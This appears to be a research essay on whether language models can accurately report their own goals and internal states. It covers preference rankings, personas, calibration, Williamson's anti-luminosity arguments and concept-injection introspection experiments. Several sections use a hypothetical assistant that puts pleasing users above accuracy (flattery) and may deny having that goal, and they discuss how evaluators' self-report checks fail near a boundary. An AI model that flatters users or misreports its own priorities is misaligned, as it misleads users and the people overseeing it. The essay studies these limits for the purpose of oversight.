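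But a model can have several rankings without having several goals. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 rankings for them. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its population rankings and forty-first in its main one. Models can evidently be confused in a structured way, and some of their apparent moral pluralism could also be confusion. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish multiple rankings from random errors that are correlated across items.

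A model can also be coherent on one topic and incoherent on another. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking for the car dilemmas but an effective 3.12 rankings for jokes. There may be a fact about whom it tends to protect but none about which jokes it finds funniest.

### Preferences that change with the role

Developers and users can also ask a model to adopt a persona. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Even professional roles can matter. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 got a near-perfect score on a standard economic test of whether spending choices fit a single utility function, but that in another study, telling models to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made them substantially less consistent.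 Andrews therefore recommends testing consistency within one role at a time.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something that stays the same across roles. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do, and found a direction in each model's internal states that predicted the choices. In Gemma, pushing the internal states along this direction for one task and against it for the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

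An "evil" persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's, at −0.146. Yet the direction found in the assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of 0.243. Pushing along that direction also changed the choices of every persona tested. So the personas seem to use some of the same machinery to rate options, but they rate different options highly. The researchers found no clear sign of an underlying set of preferences that all the personas shared.

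This makes it unclear what the assistant's self-report is about. Wilder asks whether the thing that has beliefs is the network, the network with a particular prompt, or the network with a whole conversation. The evil persona could report its own goal correctly without telling the user anything about the default assistant's goal.

### From choices to actions

For an interpretationist, a stable ranking of outcomes counts as a goal only if it also guides action. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting in answer to a hypothetical question is only slightly closer to acting on a preference than stating one is.

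*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) applies a harder test by checking whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. The seven models had very coherent preferences, and utilities fitted to their choices predicted 94.4% of new ones. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared work done for an outcome the model ranked highly with work done for one it ranked low. The work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

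One explanation is that the stated preferences don't motivate the models. Another is that training a model to do every task well keeps it from writing a worse essay for a less attractive sponsor. The second explanation is incomplete, because promising to fund something harmful did reduce quality. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which no outcome was promised. Either way, the experiment shows that a model's answers about its preferences can be consistent without predicting how hard it works.

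Choices made under uncertainty may be more informative. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues elicited a model's probabilities along with its decision, then inferred which preferences would make that decision the best one. They found that these inferred preferences described models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

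### Reporting a goal that varies

If the assistant's priorities vary with the situation, one could still average w, the weight it gives to pleasing people rather than being accurate. But the average would depend partly on what users ask for. Suppose w is 0.9 for creative writing and 0.2 for factual questions. If 20% of its conversations are about creative writing, the average is 0.34 and accuracy comes first. If that share rises to 60%, the average is 0.62 and pleasing people comes first, even though the network hasn't changed.

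An accurate report would instead state that the assistant tends to favour pleasing people when they share creative work and accuracy when they ask about facts. An evaluator can check whether that report is true. It has its own boundary cases, such as a user who wants both praise and fact-checking for a historical novel.

Reporting conditions won't be enough if the assistant switches between rankings even when the prompt stays the same, as Chawla and colleagues' results suggest some models do. It would then have to report roughly how often each ranking guides its choices. A user normally sees only one answer, and the ranking that guided it may also shape the self-report. The assistant could then say "Accuracy comes first" and be right about that answer but wrong about the next one.

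## How large is the unreliable zone, and does stating a probability remove it?

Suppose an evaluator defines an assistant as putting approval first whenever w, the weight it gives to pleasing the user, is at least 0.5. How often the assistant is wrong about whether it puts approval first then depends on how well it can estimate w. The calculation based on Halpern's model assumed that this estimate is never off by more than 0.05, but most measurements have no such limit. Their errors are usually small but occasionally large, and a normal distribution (a bell curve) often describes them well.

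### Errors near the boundary and far from it

Suppose the assistant's estimate of w is the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration. About two-thirds of its estimates fall within 0.05 of the true value. The assistant says "yes, I put approval first" when its estimate is at least 0.5, and "no" otherwise.

If the true w lies a distance d from the boundary, the answer is wrong when the error is larger than d and points towards the boundary. The chance of this is

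chance of a wrong answer = Φ(−d / 0.05)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its mean. At w = 0.5 the chance is 50%. At 0.52 it is Φ(−0.4), or 34%. At 0.60, two standard deviations from the boundary, it is 2.3%, and at 0.70 it is about 3 in 100,000.

The average depends on which assistants the evaluator tests. If w is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as it is across the thousand checkpoints, the average error is

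2 × 0.05 × 0.399 ≈ 0.040

The 0.399 is the area under Φ(−z) for z above zero, and the factor of 2 is there because the boundary has two sides. The evaluator would find the assistant right 96% of the time.

Now let w be spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, so that no assistant is more than one standard deviation from the boundary. Writing φ for the height of the bell curve, the average error is

Φ(−1) + φ(0) − φ(1) = 0.159 + 0.399 − 0.242 ≈ 0.316

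These assistants estimate w exactly as well as the others, but 32% of their answers are wrong. In the first group, 79% of errors fall in the middle tenth of the range, and fewer than 1% of answers outside it are wrong. So an accuracy of 96% is a poor guide to the accuracy of a group of models that cluster near the boundary.

Real models may well cluster there. A developer who finds that an assistant flatters people will try to lower w, but has little reason to continue once the tests stop detecting a problem. That could leave w just below 0.5, where the assistant's own answer is little more reliable than a coin toss.

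Agolli's invented set of a thousand cases illustrates the same point, though its difficult cases come from disagreement. A system's self-assessment is correct in 920 of them. Requiring the system to give up every conclusion its self-assessment rejected would change what it does in only 101 cases, and in 57 of those the rejected conclusion was well-founded.

A more precise estimate shrinks the unreliable zone but does not eliminate it. If the standard deviation fell to 0.025, the error rate would halve to 2% across the whole range and fall from 32% to about 20% in the narrow band, but it would still be 50% at w = 0.5.

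### The price of caution

A false "yes" can do harm, for example if a company withdraws any assistant that says it puts approval first. Suppose the evaluator wants every assistant without the goal to have at most a 1% chance of saying "yes". The hardest case is an assistant just below 0.5. Since 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, the cut-off for the estimate has to rise to 0.5 + 2.326 × 0.05, or about 0.616.

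| True w | Says "yes" with a cut-off of 0.5 | Says "yes" with a cut-off of 0.616 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.52 | 66% | 3% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.70 | over 99.9% | 95% |

An assistant at w = 0.60 has the goal by a fair margin but now says so only 37% of the time. If w is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of assistants with the goal that deny having it rises from 4% to 23%. A safety evaluator would probably worry more about these denials than about false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to 0.384 would limit denials to 1% even at the boundary, but false alarms would then be as common as denials were before.

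The evaluator could also allow a third answer, "too close to call", for estimates between 0.384 and 0.616. No assistant would then have more than about a 1% chance of giving a wrong verdict. If w were spread evenly from 0 to 1, assistants would give this third answer 23% of the time. Those with w between 0.45 and 0.55 would give it 96% of the time, so the evaluator would learn that they are near the boundary but almost nothing about which side they are on.

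### What calibration achieves

A natural reply is that the assistant should give a probability instead of a verdict. If w is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then, ignoring a small correction near the ends of the range,

probability that w is at least 0.5 = Φ((estimate − 0.5) / 0.05)

An estimate of 0.52 gives a 66% probability that the assistant has the goal, and an estimate of 0.60 gives 98%. An assistant that states these probabilities is calibrated, which means, for example, that it has the goal in 66% of the cases where it says "66%".

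Stating a probability is a real improvement on a plain "yes", which doesn't distinguish an estimate of 0.501 from one of 0.9. It also lets listeners set their own cut-offs, so a company might investigate at 5% while a user might not care below 50%. And because calibration is a property of a large collection of reports, it does not require luminosity. An assistant can be calibrated even if it can never tell which side of the boundary it is on when it is close to it.

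Stating a probability helps less with any particular assistant near the boundary. When w is exactly 0.5, the probability the assistant states depends on the error in its estimate, and the formula makes every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The assistant will be more than 90% sure that it has the goal one time in ten, and more than 90% sure that it doesn't just as often. At w = 0.52, it will state a probability below 50% on 34% of occasions, exactly as often as it wrongly said "no" before.

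Calibration also depends on the mix of models. Suppose the assistant keeps using the formula when every w lies between 0.45 and 0.55. When its estimate is 0.60, it still reports "98%", but only 86% of the assistants with that estimate have the goal. A calibration check on the full range of checkpoints would not have revealed the problem.

Calibration alone doesn't make a report informative. If half of all assistants put approval first, assistants that always report a 50% chance that they do are perfectly calibrated, but their reports don't show which ones do. Researchers therefore also measure how well a model's probabilities distinguish true cases from false ones.

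### Probabilities have boundaries too

According to Williamson's argument in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* (2008), the assistant cannot always know its own probability that it has the goal, just as it cannot always know whether it has the goal. He argues that a rule for thinking is trivial if people are always in a position to know whether they are following it. "Say yes only if your probability is at least 90%" is not trivial, so people cannot always know whether they are following it. Probabilities can change gradually, and someone at 90.1% is in almost the same position as someone at 89.9%.

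*Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* reconstructs a 2012 lecture in which Williamson considers how probable a condition is on a person's evidence, rather than whether the person knows that it holds. He argues that luminosity fails even if it requires only that the condition be at least 90% probable whenever it holds. He assumes that the evidence is equally blurred in both directions. Close to the boundary, the evidence then fits cases where the condition fails almost as well as cases where it holds, so the condition's probability falls towards one half. Any requirement above one half therefore fails somewhere. In the checkpoint example, the probability that the assistant states averages 61% at w = 0.52 and does not average 90% until w is about 0.59.

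The lecture also considers a weaker match between a thinker and the facts, in which the expected value of a quantity always equals its true value. For example, if it is four o'clock and your evidence gives a probability of one-third each to three, four and five, the expected time is four. But the match fails at a quantity's highest value if the evidence there leaves lower values open. If the true value is 10, the highest possible, and the evidence gives an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of 9, the expected value is 9.8. An assistant at w = 1 is in this position, because there are no higher values of w to balance the lower ones that its evidence leaves open.

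It is less clear how much this should concern an evaluator, because the assistant only has to state a suitable number, which it could do without knowing what its probability is. A practical problem arises if putting the estimate into words adds a second error. If that error is independent of the first and just as large, the combined standard deviation is about 0.071. An assistant that ignored the second error would report "98%" when its final figure was 0.60, although the correct probability would be 92%. Developers with a good record of past reports and true values of w could correct for this from outside.

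### The unmarked clock

A person can know something even when their own evidence makes it very unlikely that they know it. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) describes a clock with one hand and an unmarked dial, which you look at from some distance away. The hand points to exactly 4:00, and your eyesight is good enough for you to know that the time shown is between 3:55 and 4:05.

Had the hand pointed to 4:01, you would have known that it was between 3:56 and 4:06. You would not have known that it was between 3:55 and 4:05, since for all you knew it was at 4:06. So you know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 only if the hand is at exactly 4:00. But you can't tell where it is within that range. If the hand moves in steps of one minute, there are eleven possible positions, and if they are all equally likely on your evidence, the probability that you know what you do in fact know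 is 1 in 11. With a margin of h steps on each side, the probability is

1 / (2h + 1)

With steps of one second, h is 300 and the probability falls to 1 in 601. Your eyesight hasn't changed, and you still know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05.

Williamson assumes that your evidence is everything you know, but a different view of evidence would change little. As long as the evidence leaves a range of positions open, the probability that you know is 1 divided by the number of positions in that range. A stricter standard for knowledge lowers this probability because it widens the margin. Uncertainty about the width of the margin weakens the result somewhat. If, given your evidence, the margin is equally likely to be wider or narrower than it actually is, the probability that you know is at most one half and may still be close to zero.

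In a more detailed version, Williamson distinguishes where the hand is from where it appears to be, and assumes that you always know where it appears to be. When the two match, the probability is still 1/(2h + 1). Williamson doubts that people have this perfect access to appearances and writes, "The inner world is not much easier to know than the outer."

The assistant can be in the same position. Suppose at checkpoint 700 it knows that its w is within 0.05 of 0.7, and therefore that it is at one of the 101 checkpoints from 650 to 750. At every other checkpoint it would know a slightly different range, so on its own evidence the probability that it knows this exact range is 1 in 101.

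The claim that matters to an evaluator, "I put approval first", is much less precise, and the effect on it is much smaller. With the same margin, the assistant knows that it puts approval first from checkpoint 550 onwards. At checkpoint 550, its evidence leaves open checkpoints 500 to 600. It knows this at 51 of those 101 checkpoints, so the probability that it knows is about one half. By checkpoint 600, the probability is 1. Extremely improbable knowledge is therefore a bigger problem for reports such as "my w is between 0.65 and 0.75" than for "I put approval first".

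*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* argues that Williamson's clock argument needs non-standard assumptions about what otherwise looks like a standard case of observational error. In an ordinary measurement, we would expect the likely values to be centred on the reading, but in Williamson's simplest model, the positions your knowledge leaves open are centred on the hand's true position. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, defend rival models in which anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Their models avoid a strange consequence of Williamson's, that someone's evidence can make it very probable that it is raining but they don't know it is.

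If Williamson is right, a model instructed to answer only when it knows could have excellent evidence that it should stay silent when it ought to answer. He imagines a case in which it is rational for Hamlet to act only if he knows a certain fact. Hamlet does know it, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't know it. Williamson says that acting is still rational, and that if Hamlet holds back he has a good excuse but no justification.

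### What models can tell about their own answers

So far the assistant has had a good estimate of w and a formula for turning it into a probability, but real models may have neither. The clearest evidence on this comes from factual questions, where researchers can check the answers.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 0.85 for the classifier and 0.74 for the model's own assessment when Mistral-7B-Instruct answered trivia questions. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so the model ranked about 26% of these pairs wrongly and the classifier about 15%. On other sets of questions, using only the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer could have achieved most of the classifier's success. Agolli traces the method of asking the model to Kadavath and colleagues,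 who found in 2022 that models could judge their own answers somewhat reliably.

A classifier might also predict a model's mistakes just by recognising hard questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three similarly sized models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal states as it read the question or another model's. If a model's states hold private information about its chances of answering correctly, classifiers using them should be more accurate than those using another model's states. On the full sets of questions, they mostly weren't more accurate.

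One reason is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a classifier that predicted one model's success would usually predict another's. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but none for mathematical ones. Every classifier also did much worse on these factual questions than on the full sets, which the researchers attribute to models being less certain about such questions.

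An assistant's estimate of its own w could similarly be an estimate of what assistants are usually like. It would then be accurate for most assistants but inaccurate for one whose training had gone wrong.

### Confidence without caution

A useful probability should also have something to do with what the model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer a question or decline. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining scored zero. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so answering is worthwhile only if

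c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

When the penalty for a mistake is 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The threshold rises to 99% when the penalty is 100 points.

The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but the models almost never declined to answer, even when declining was clearly the better choice. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

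The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, this improved the scores of all ten models listed when the penalty for a wrong answer was at least 10 points. GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it. The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because all ten scores were still negative, and declining every question would have scored zero. The models' stated confidence was also poorly calibrated on this exam. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. Even for the best-calibrated of the ten models,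 the gap was 47 points.

Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing a model's internal confidence changes how often it declines. The two results are compatible if the number a model states is a poor guide to the confidence that drives its decisions, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is possible. In *Losing confidence in luminosity*, Waxman defines someone's confidence in a claim as the objective chance that they will rely on it in practical reasoning. By that definition, a model that says it is 60% sure and answers regardless of the penalty has misreported its confidence. Similarly, if an assistant says there is a 70% chance that it puts accuracy first, that number may be unrelated to how it weighs accuracy when it writes a reply.

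### When the question changes the state

Training gives a model at least some reason to represent its confidence in a factual answer. Researchers also ask models to rate states such as happiness on a numerical scale, sometimes as evidence about the models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with measurements of the models' internal states. They tested eight models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, in 100 ten-turn conversations each.

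For each of four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished contrasting responses, such as happy and sad ones. Shifting the activity along that direction changed how another model judged the responses, which suggests that the directions measure roughly what they should. At every turn, the researchers asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer from the conversation so they could not affect later turns.

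Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding internal measurements fell. Even where a rating was clearly and positively related to the internal state before the question, that state explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating on average, compared with 13.6% for the state at the moment the model began its answer. The question itself had moved the internal state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with where it stood after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far.

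When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model along the direction for the state it was rating, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. To that extent the ratings were grounded, mostly in the model's state after the question had been asked. But they were not specific to the state being rated. The rating was related more strongly to its own state than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B rated its happiness, the rating followed its measured interest far more closely than its measured wellbeing. Ratings also changed little when the question was about the user's happiness instead of the model's. Larger models' ratings were no more specific, and they followed the state before the question no more closely.

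The disturbance caused by asking may matter less for goals than for moods. Asking an assistant about its priorities does not change its weights, so if w is a stable feature of the network, the question leaves it unchanged. The lack of specificity is harder to dismiss. If an assistant rates its wish to please the user at 7 out of 10, an evaluator would need to check that the number changes with w and doesn't change just as much when the conversation becomes more interesting.

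## What do experiments show about models reporting their internal states?

To check a model's report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is, and the surest way to know is to create it themselves. As the model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In a method called concept injection, researchers add a known pattern to these activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

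### Planting a thought

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the model's answer, and on control trials left the activations unchanged.

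Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and grounded inside the network, and also requires the model to register some fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the most likely next word. A correct answer is harder to produce this way if they ask whether it has an unexpected thought, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't make the model say "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether models register such a fact first.

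A trial counted as a success if the model coherently reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and one of the two best in the experiment, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most effective strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, the production models never reported detecting a thought.

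The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the reported detections. The detection rate was still 18% when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so the reports were not just a way to bring up the concept. But the model did need to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, and only two of 50 responses suggested any awareness of the concept.

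### How strong does the injection have to be?

A very weak injection barely changes the model's state, so an argument like Williamson's predicts that the model will not always know about it. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 typically denied detecting weak injections and succeeded most often at strengths 2 and 4. Strength here is the number by which the researcher multiplies the injected pattern. At high strengths, the concept dominated the model's replies. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, the model replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Still stronger injections often produced garbled text.

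*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives figures for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and 39.0% at strength 4, with no false alarms. Since strength 0 is the boundary between having an injected thought and not having one, these figures measure how far from the boundary the model must be before it can report which side it is on. To estimate that distance, suppose that the model has a noisy internal signal and says "yes" when the signal passes a cut-off, like the assistant with its estimate of w. If the noise follows a bell curve, both figures fit the equation

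chance of a "yes" = Φ((strength − 4.6) / 2.1)

The chance of a "yes" would then reach 50% at a strength of 4.6 and 95% at about 8. This is only a rough guide, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will always fit two measurements. The curve also implies false alarms on about 1.4% of control trials, but the researchers found none. They also found that Gemma was best at detecting and naming concepts at strength 4. If stronger injections disrupt the model before its answers become dependable, there may be no strength above which it answers reliably.

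The errors are one-sided, so a "yes" from Gemma is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection of strength 4, a "no" lowers the probability only from 50% to 38%.

Weak injections don't account for all the misses. At strength 4, Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never, and it detected 258 of the 500 concepts less than 32% of the time. Lindsey also reports that Opus 4.1 missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others. One could reply that injecting "monuments" is closer to injecting nothing in the respect that matters, because it has less effect on the parts of the network that produce the answer. But if "close to the boundary" just means "hard for this model to detect", every failure is a boundary failure by definition. Srinivasan's remark that similarity depends partly on a thinker's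 dispositions could lead to the same circularity.

### Apples

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials on which the model named the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses but named the right concept in only 13.9%. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

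Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of those cases its guess was "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should instead have been related to it in meaning.

The models may sometimes name the injected concept correctly only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but, for injections in the middle and later layers, mentioned the concept much less. Its wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while the right word could take about 43. In another test, the researchers inserted the injected concept into the conversation as the model's reply to the instructions, such as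 an unexplained "Bread." This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.

The models may also say "yes" without detecting an injected thought. At many layers, they said "yes" about as often when asked whether *another* model had an injected thought as when asked about themselves. Even at a layer and strength where Qwen rarely said this of another model, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that Qwen detects something, because it reported its own injected thoughts more often than it said "yes" to any of these other questions. If the same holds for goals, a model might correctly report that something odd was influencing its replies and then name whichever influence came to mind most readily.

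### An odd state or an odd prompt?

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model is in an unusual state on every trial with an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates injections from unusual states by adding trials with no injection but a strange prompt, such as one telling the model that it is obsessed with sushi and must bring it up in every response. When models could answer only "injected" or "not injected", Gemma 3 27B chose "injected" on 10.9% of trials with real injections and 48.5% of trials with strange prompts.

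That comparison is a little unfair, because a model with only two possible answers might reasonably count an obsessive prompt as a planted thought. Singh and colleagues therefore also let models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B identified 40.2% of real injections correctly but labeled 37.6% as prompt manipulations, so it could hardly distinguish the two. For 55% of the manipulated prompts, it answered that nothing had happened, even though it could read the strange text. A model that misses something this obvious may be bad at the task for reasons unrelated to introspection.

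Claude models may do better at separating thoughts from text, though Singh and colleagues could not test the version Lindsey used. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what it was thinking about. All the Claude models performed well above chance, so they had not simply mistaken the injected concept for part of the text.

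In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of the conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that came before the word, the model said it was intentional. So its answer depended on its earlier internal state and not just on how odd the word looked. The answer was still false, because Lindsey had put the word there, which shows that a model's report of an intention can be based on a real internal state and still be wrong about what that state did.

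In other experiments, researchers ask models to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model example sentences with such labels, and it learned to label new sentences correctly. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only the words of each sentence, and these did at least as well as the model. They also created labels that matched a pattern in the activations but not the meaning of the sentences. With these labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the more common label, so it had probably been classifying the sentences rather than its own activations.

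### What counts as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan count an accurate report as introspection if it is causally linked to the internal state, even if that link runs through the model's rereading of its own text. Singh and colleagues write that Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2025, under which a model introspects only if its report is more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. Rereading its own text gives the model no such advantage, because an outsider could read the text just as easily.

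*Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favour the short or long term. Each model predicted itself better than a second model did, even though the second model had been trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The researchers had no success with more complex tasks.

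*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether models can report their knowledge of language without any fine-tuning, and the results were negative. Researchers can tell which sentences a model treats as acceptable from the probabilities it assigns to them, and they can also ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. A model's answers may therefore be accurate about English grammar without being better evidence about that model than about others.

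Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both an advantage over outsiders and a network that represents its own states *as* its own states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. Such a rule could detect injections very reliably without monitoring itself, just as a model can classify film reviews without introspecting about its view of the film. They make the same point about the models in *Looking Inward*, which could have worked out their answer internally and read the required feature off it.

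Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject part of this criticism. They count detecting an anomaly as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria.

Song and colleagues' condition matters to an evaluator deciding whether to ask the assistant at all. If the assistant concludes from rereading its past replies that it puts pleasing people first, the evaluator could have read those replies herself. She would learn something new from its report if it could detect that an update had raised w before any reply showed the change. The condition that Singh and colleagues add matters less for a single answer. A smoke alarm is useful without any concept of fire, but it also goes off when someone burns toast. Similarly, a model that relied on a cue such as the size of its activations would report wrongly whenever the cue appeared without the state,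 or the state without the cue.

### From the injected pattern to the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces part of the path that leads Gemma 3 27B to say "yes". When there is no injection, certain features of the network's activity, which the researchers call gates, push the model towards "no". An injected pattern activates some of a very large number of other features, each of which responds to disturbances in a particular direction, and these reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The reset had less effect on naming. When the researchers began the model's answer with words saying that it had detected a thought, the rate at which it named the right concept fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting and naming are largely separate.

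The gates seem to form when developers train the model as an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from several stages of its training show that its false alarms fell to nearly zero only after it had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Reversing the preferences in a similar training run made the model claim to detect an injection more often when there was none than when there was one.

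Assistant training may also make models too reluctant to say "yes". When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A lower cut-off for saying "yes" could explain both increases without any improvement in the underlying signal. If the noise follows a bell curve and the original model's true false-alarm rate was about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero, then the original model was just as good at telling the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers also trained a fixed pattern to add to the network's activity. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and produced no false alarms, which is harder to explain by a lower cut-off.

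Zou and colleagues set a task that removes the bias towards "yes" or "no". They injected a concept at one of ten words, or at none, and asked the model for the label of the altered word. On trials with an injection, Qwen3-4B was right 54% of the time on average, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. These figures are for favourable conditions, because the researchers used the layer, strength and 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The results also depended on the labels. When there was no injection, Llama correctly answered "none" 97% of the time if the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but only 13% of the time if they were digits in random order.

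In each model, one group of attention heads affected whether the model reported an altered word, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which word it reported. When the researchers made these later heads attend to a different word, the models tended to report that word instead, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. The reports therefore track the injection only when these heads attend to the altered word.

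Finding the altered sentence may also be an easy task for a network. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a version with nine sentences and compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a simple classifier that read its activations. Very early in training, the classifier found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, so the network's design alone can carry traces of an injection forward to where the model answers.

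The model learned to use a readily available signal, so its success is little evidence about states that leave no such signal. Its success also depended on the layer where the injection was made. When Rubin and colleagues injected at the same strength six layers later, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Unlike a sudden disturbance at one sentence, the weight an assistant gives to pleasing people may be spread across the whole network and present in every conversation, so the assistant may have nothing unusual to detect.

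### Failing everywhere and failing at the boundary

Some models fail to report a change in their internal state even when it is easy to detect. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. The main measure was the probability that a trial with a real change would get a higher detection score than one without. It was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, where guessing would give 0.5. In the two models that Ferrara studied most closely, a simple classifier reading the same activations detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and it made no errors at the last layer before the answer.

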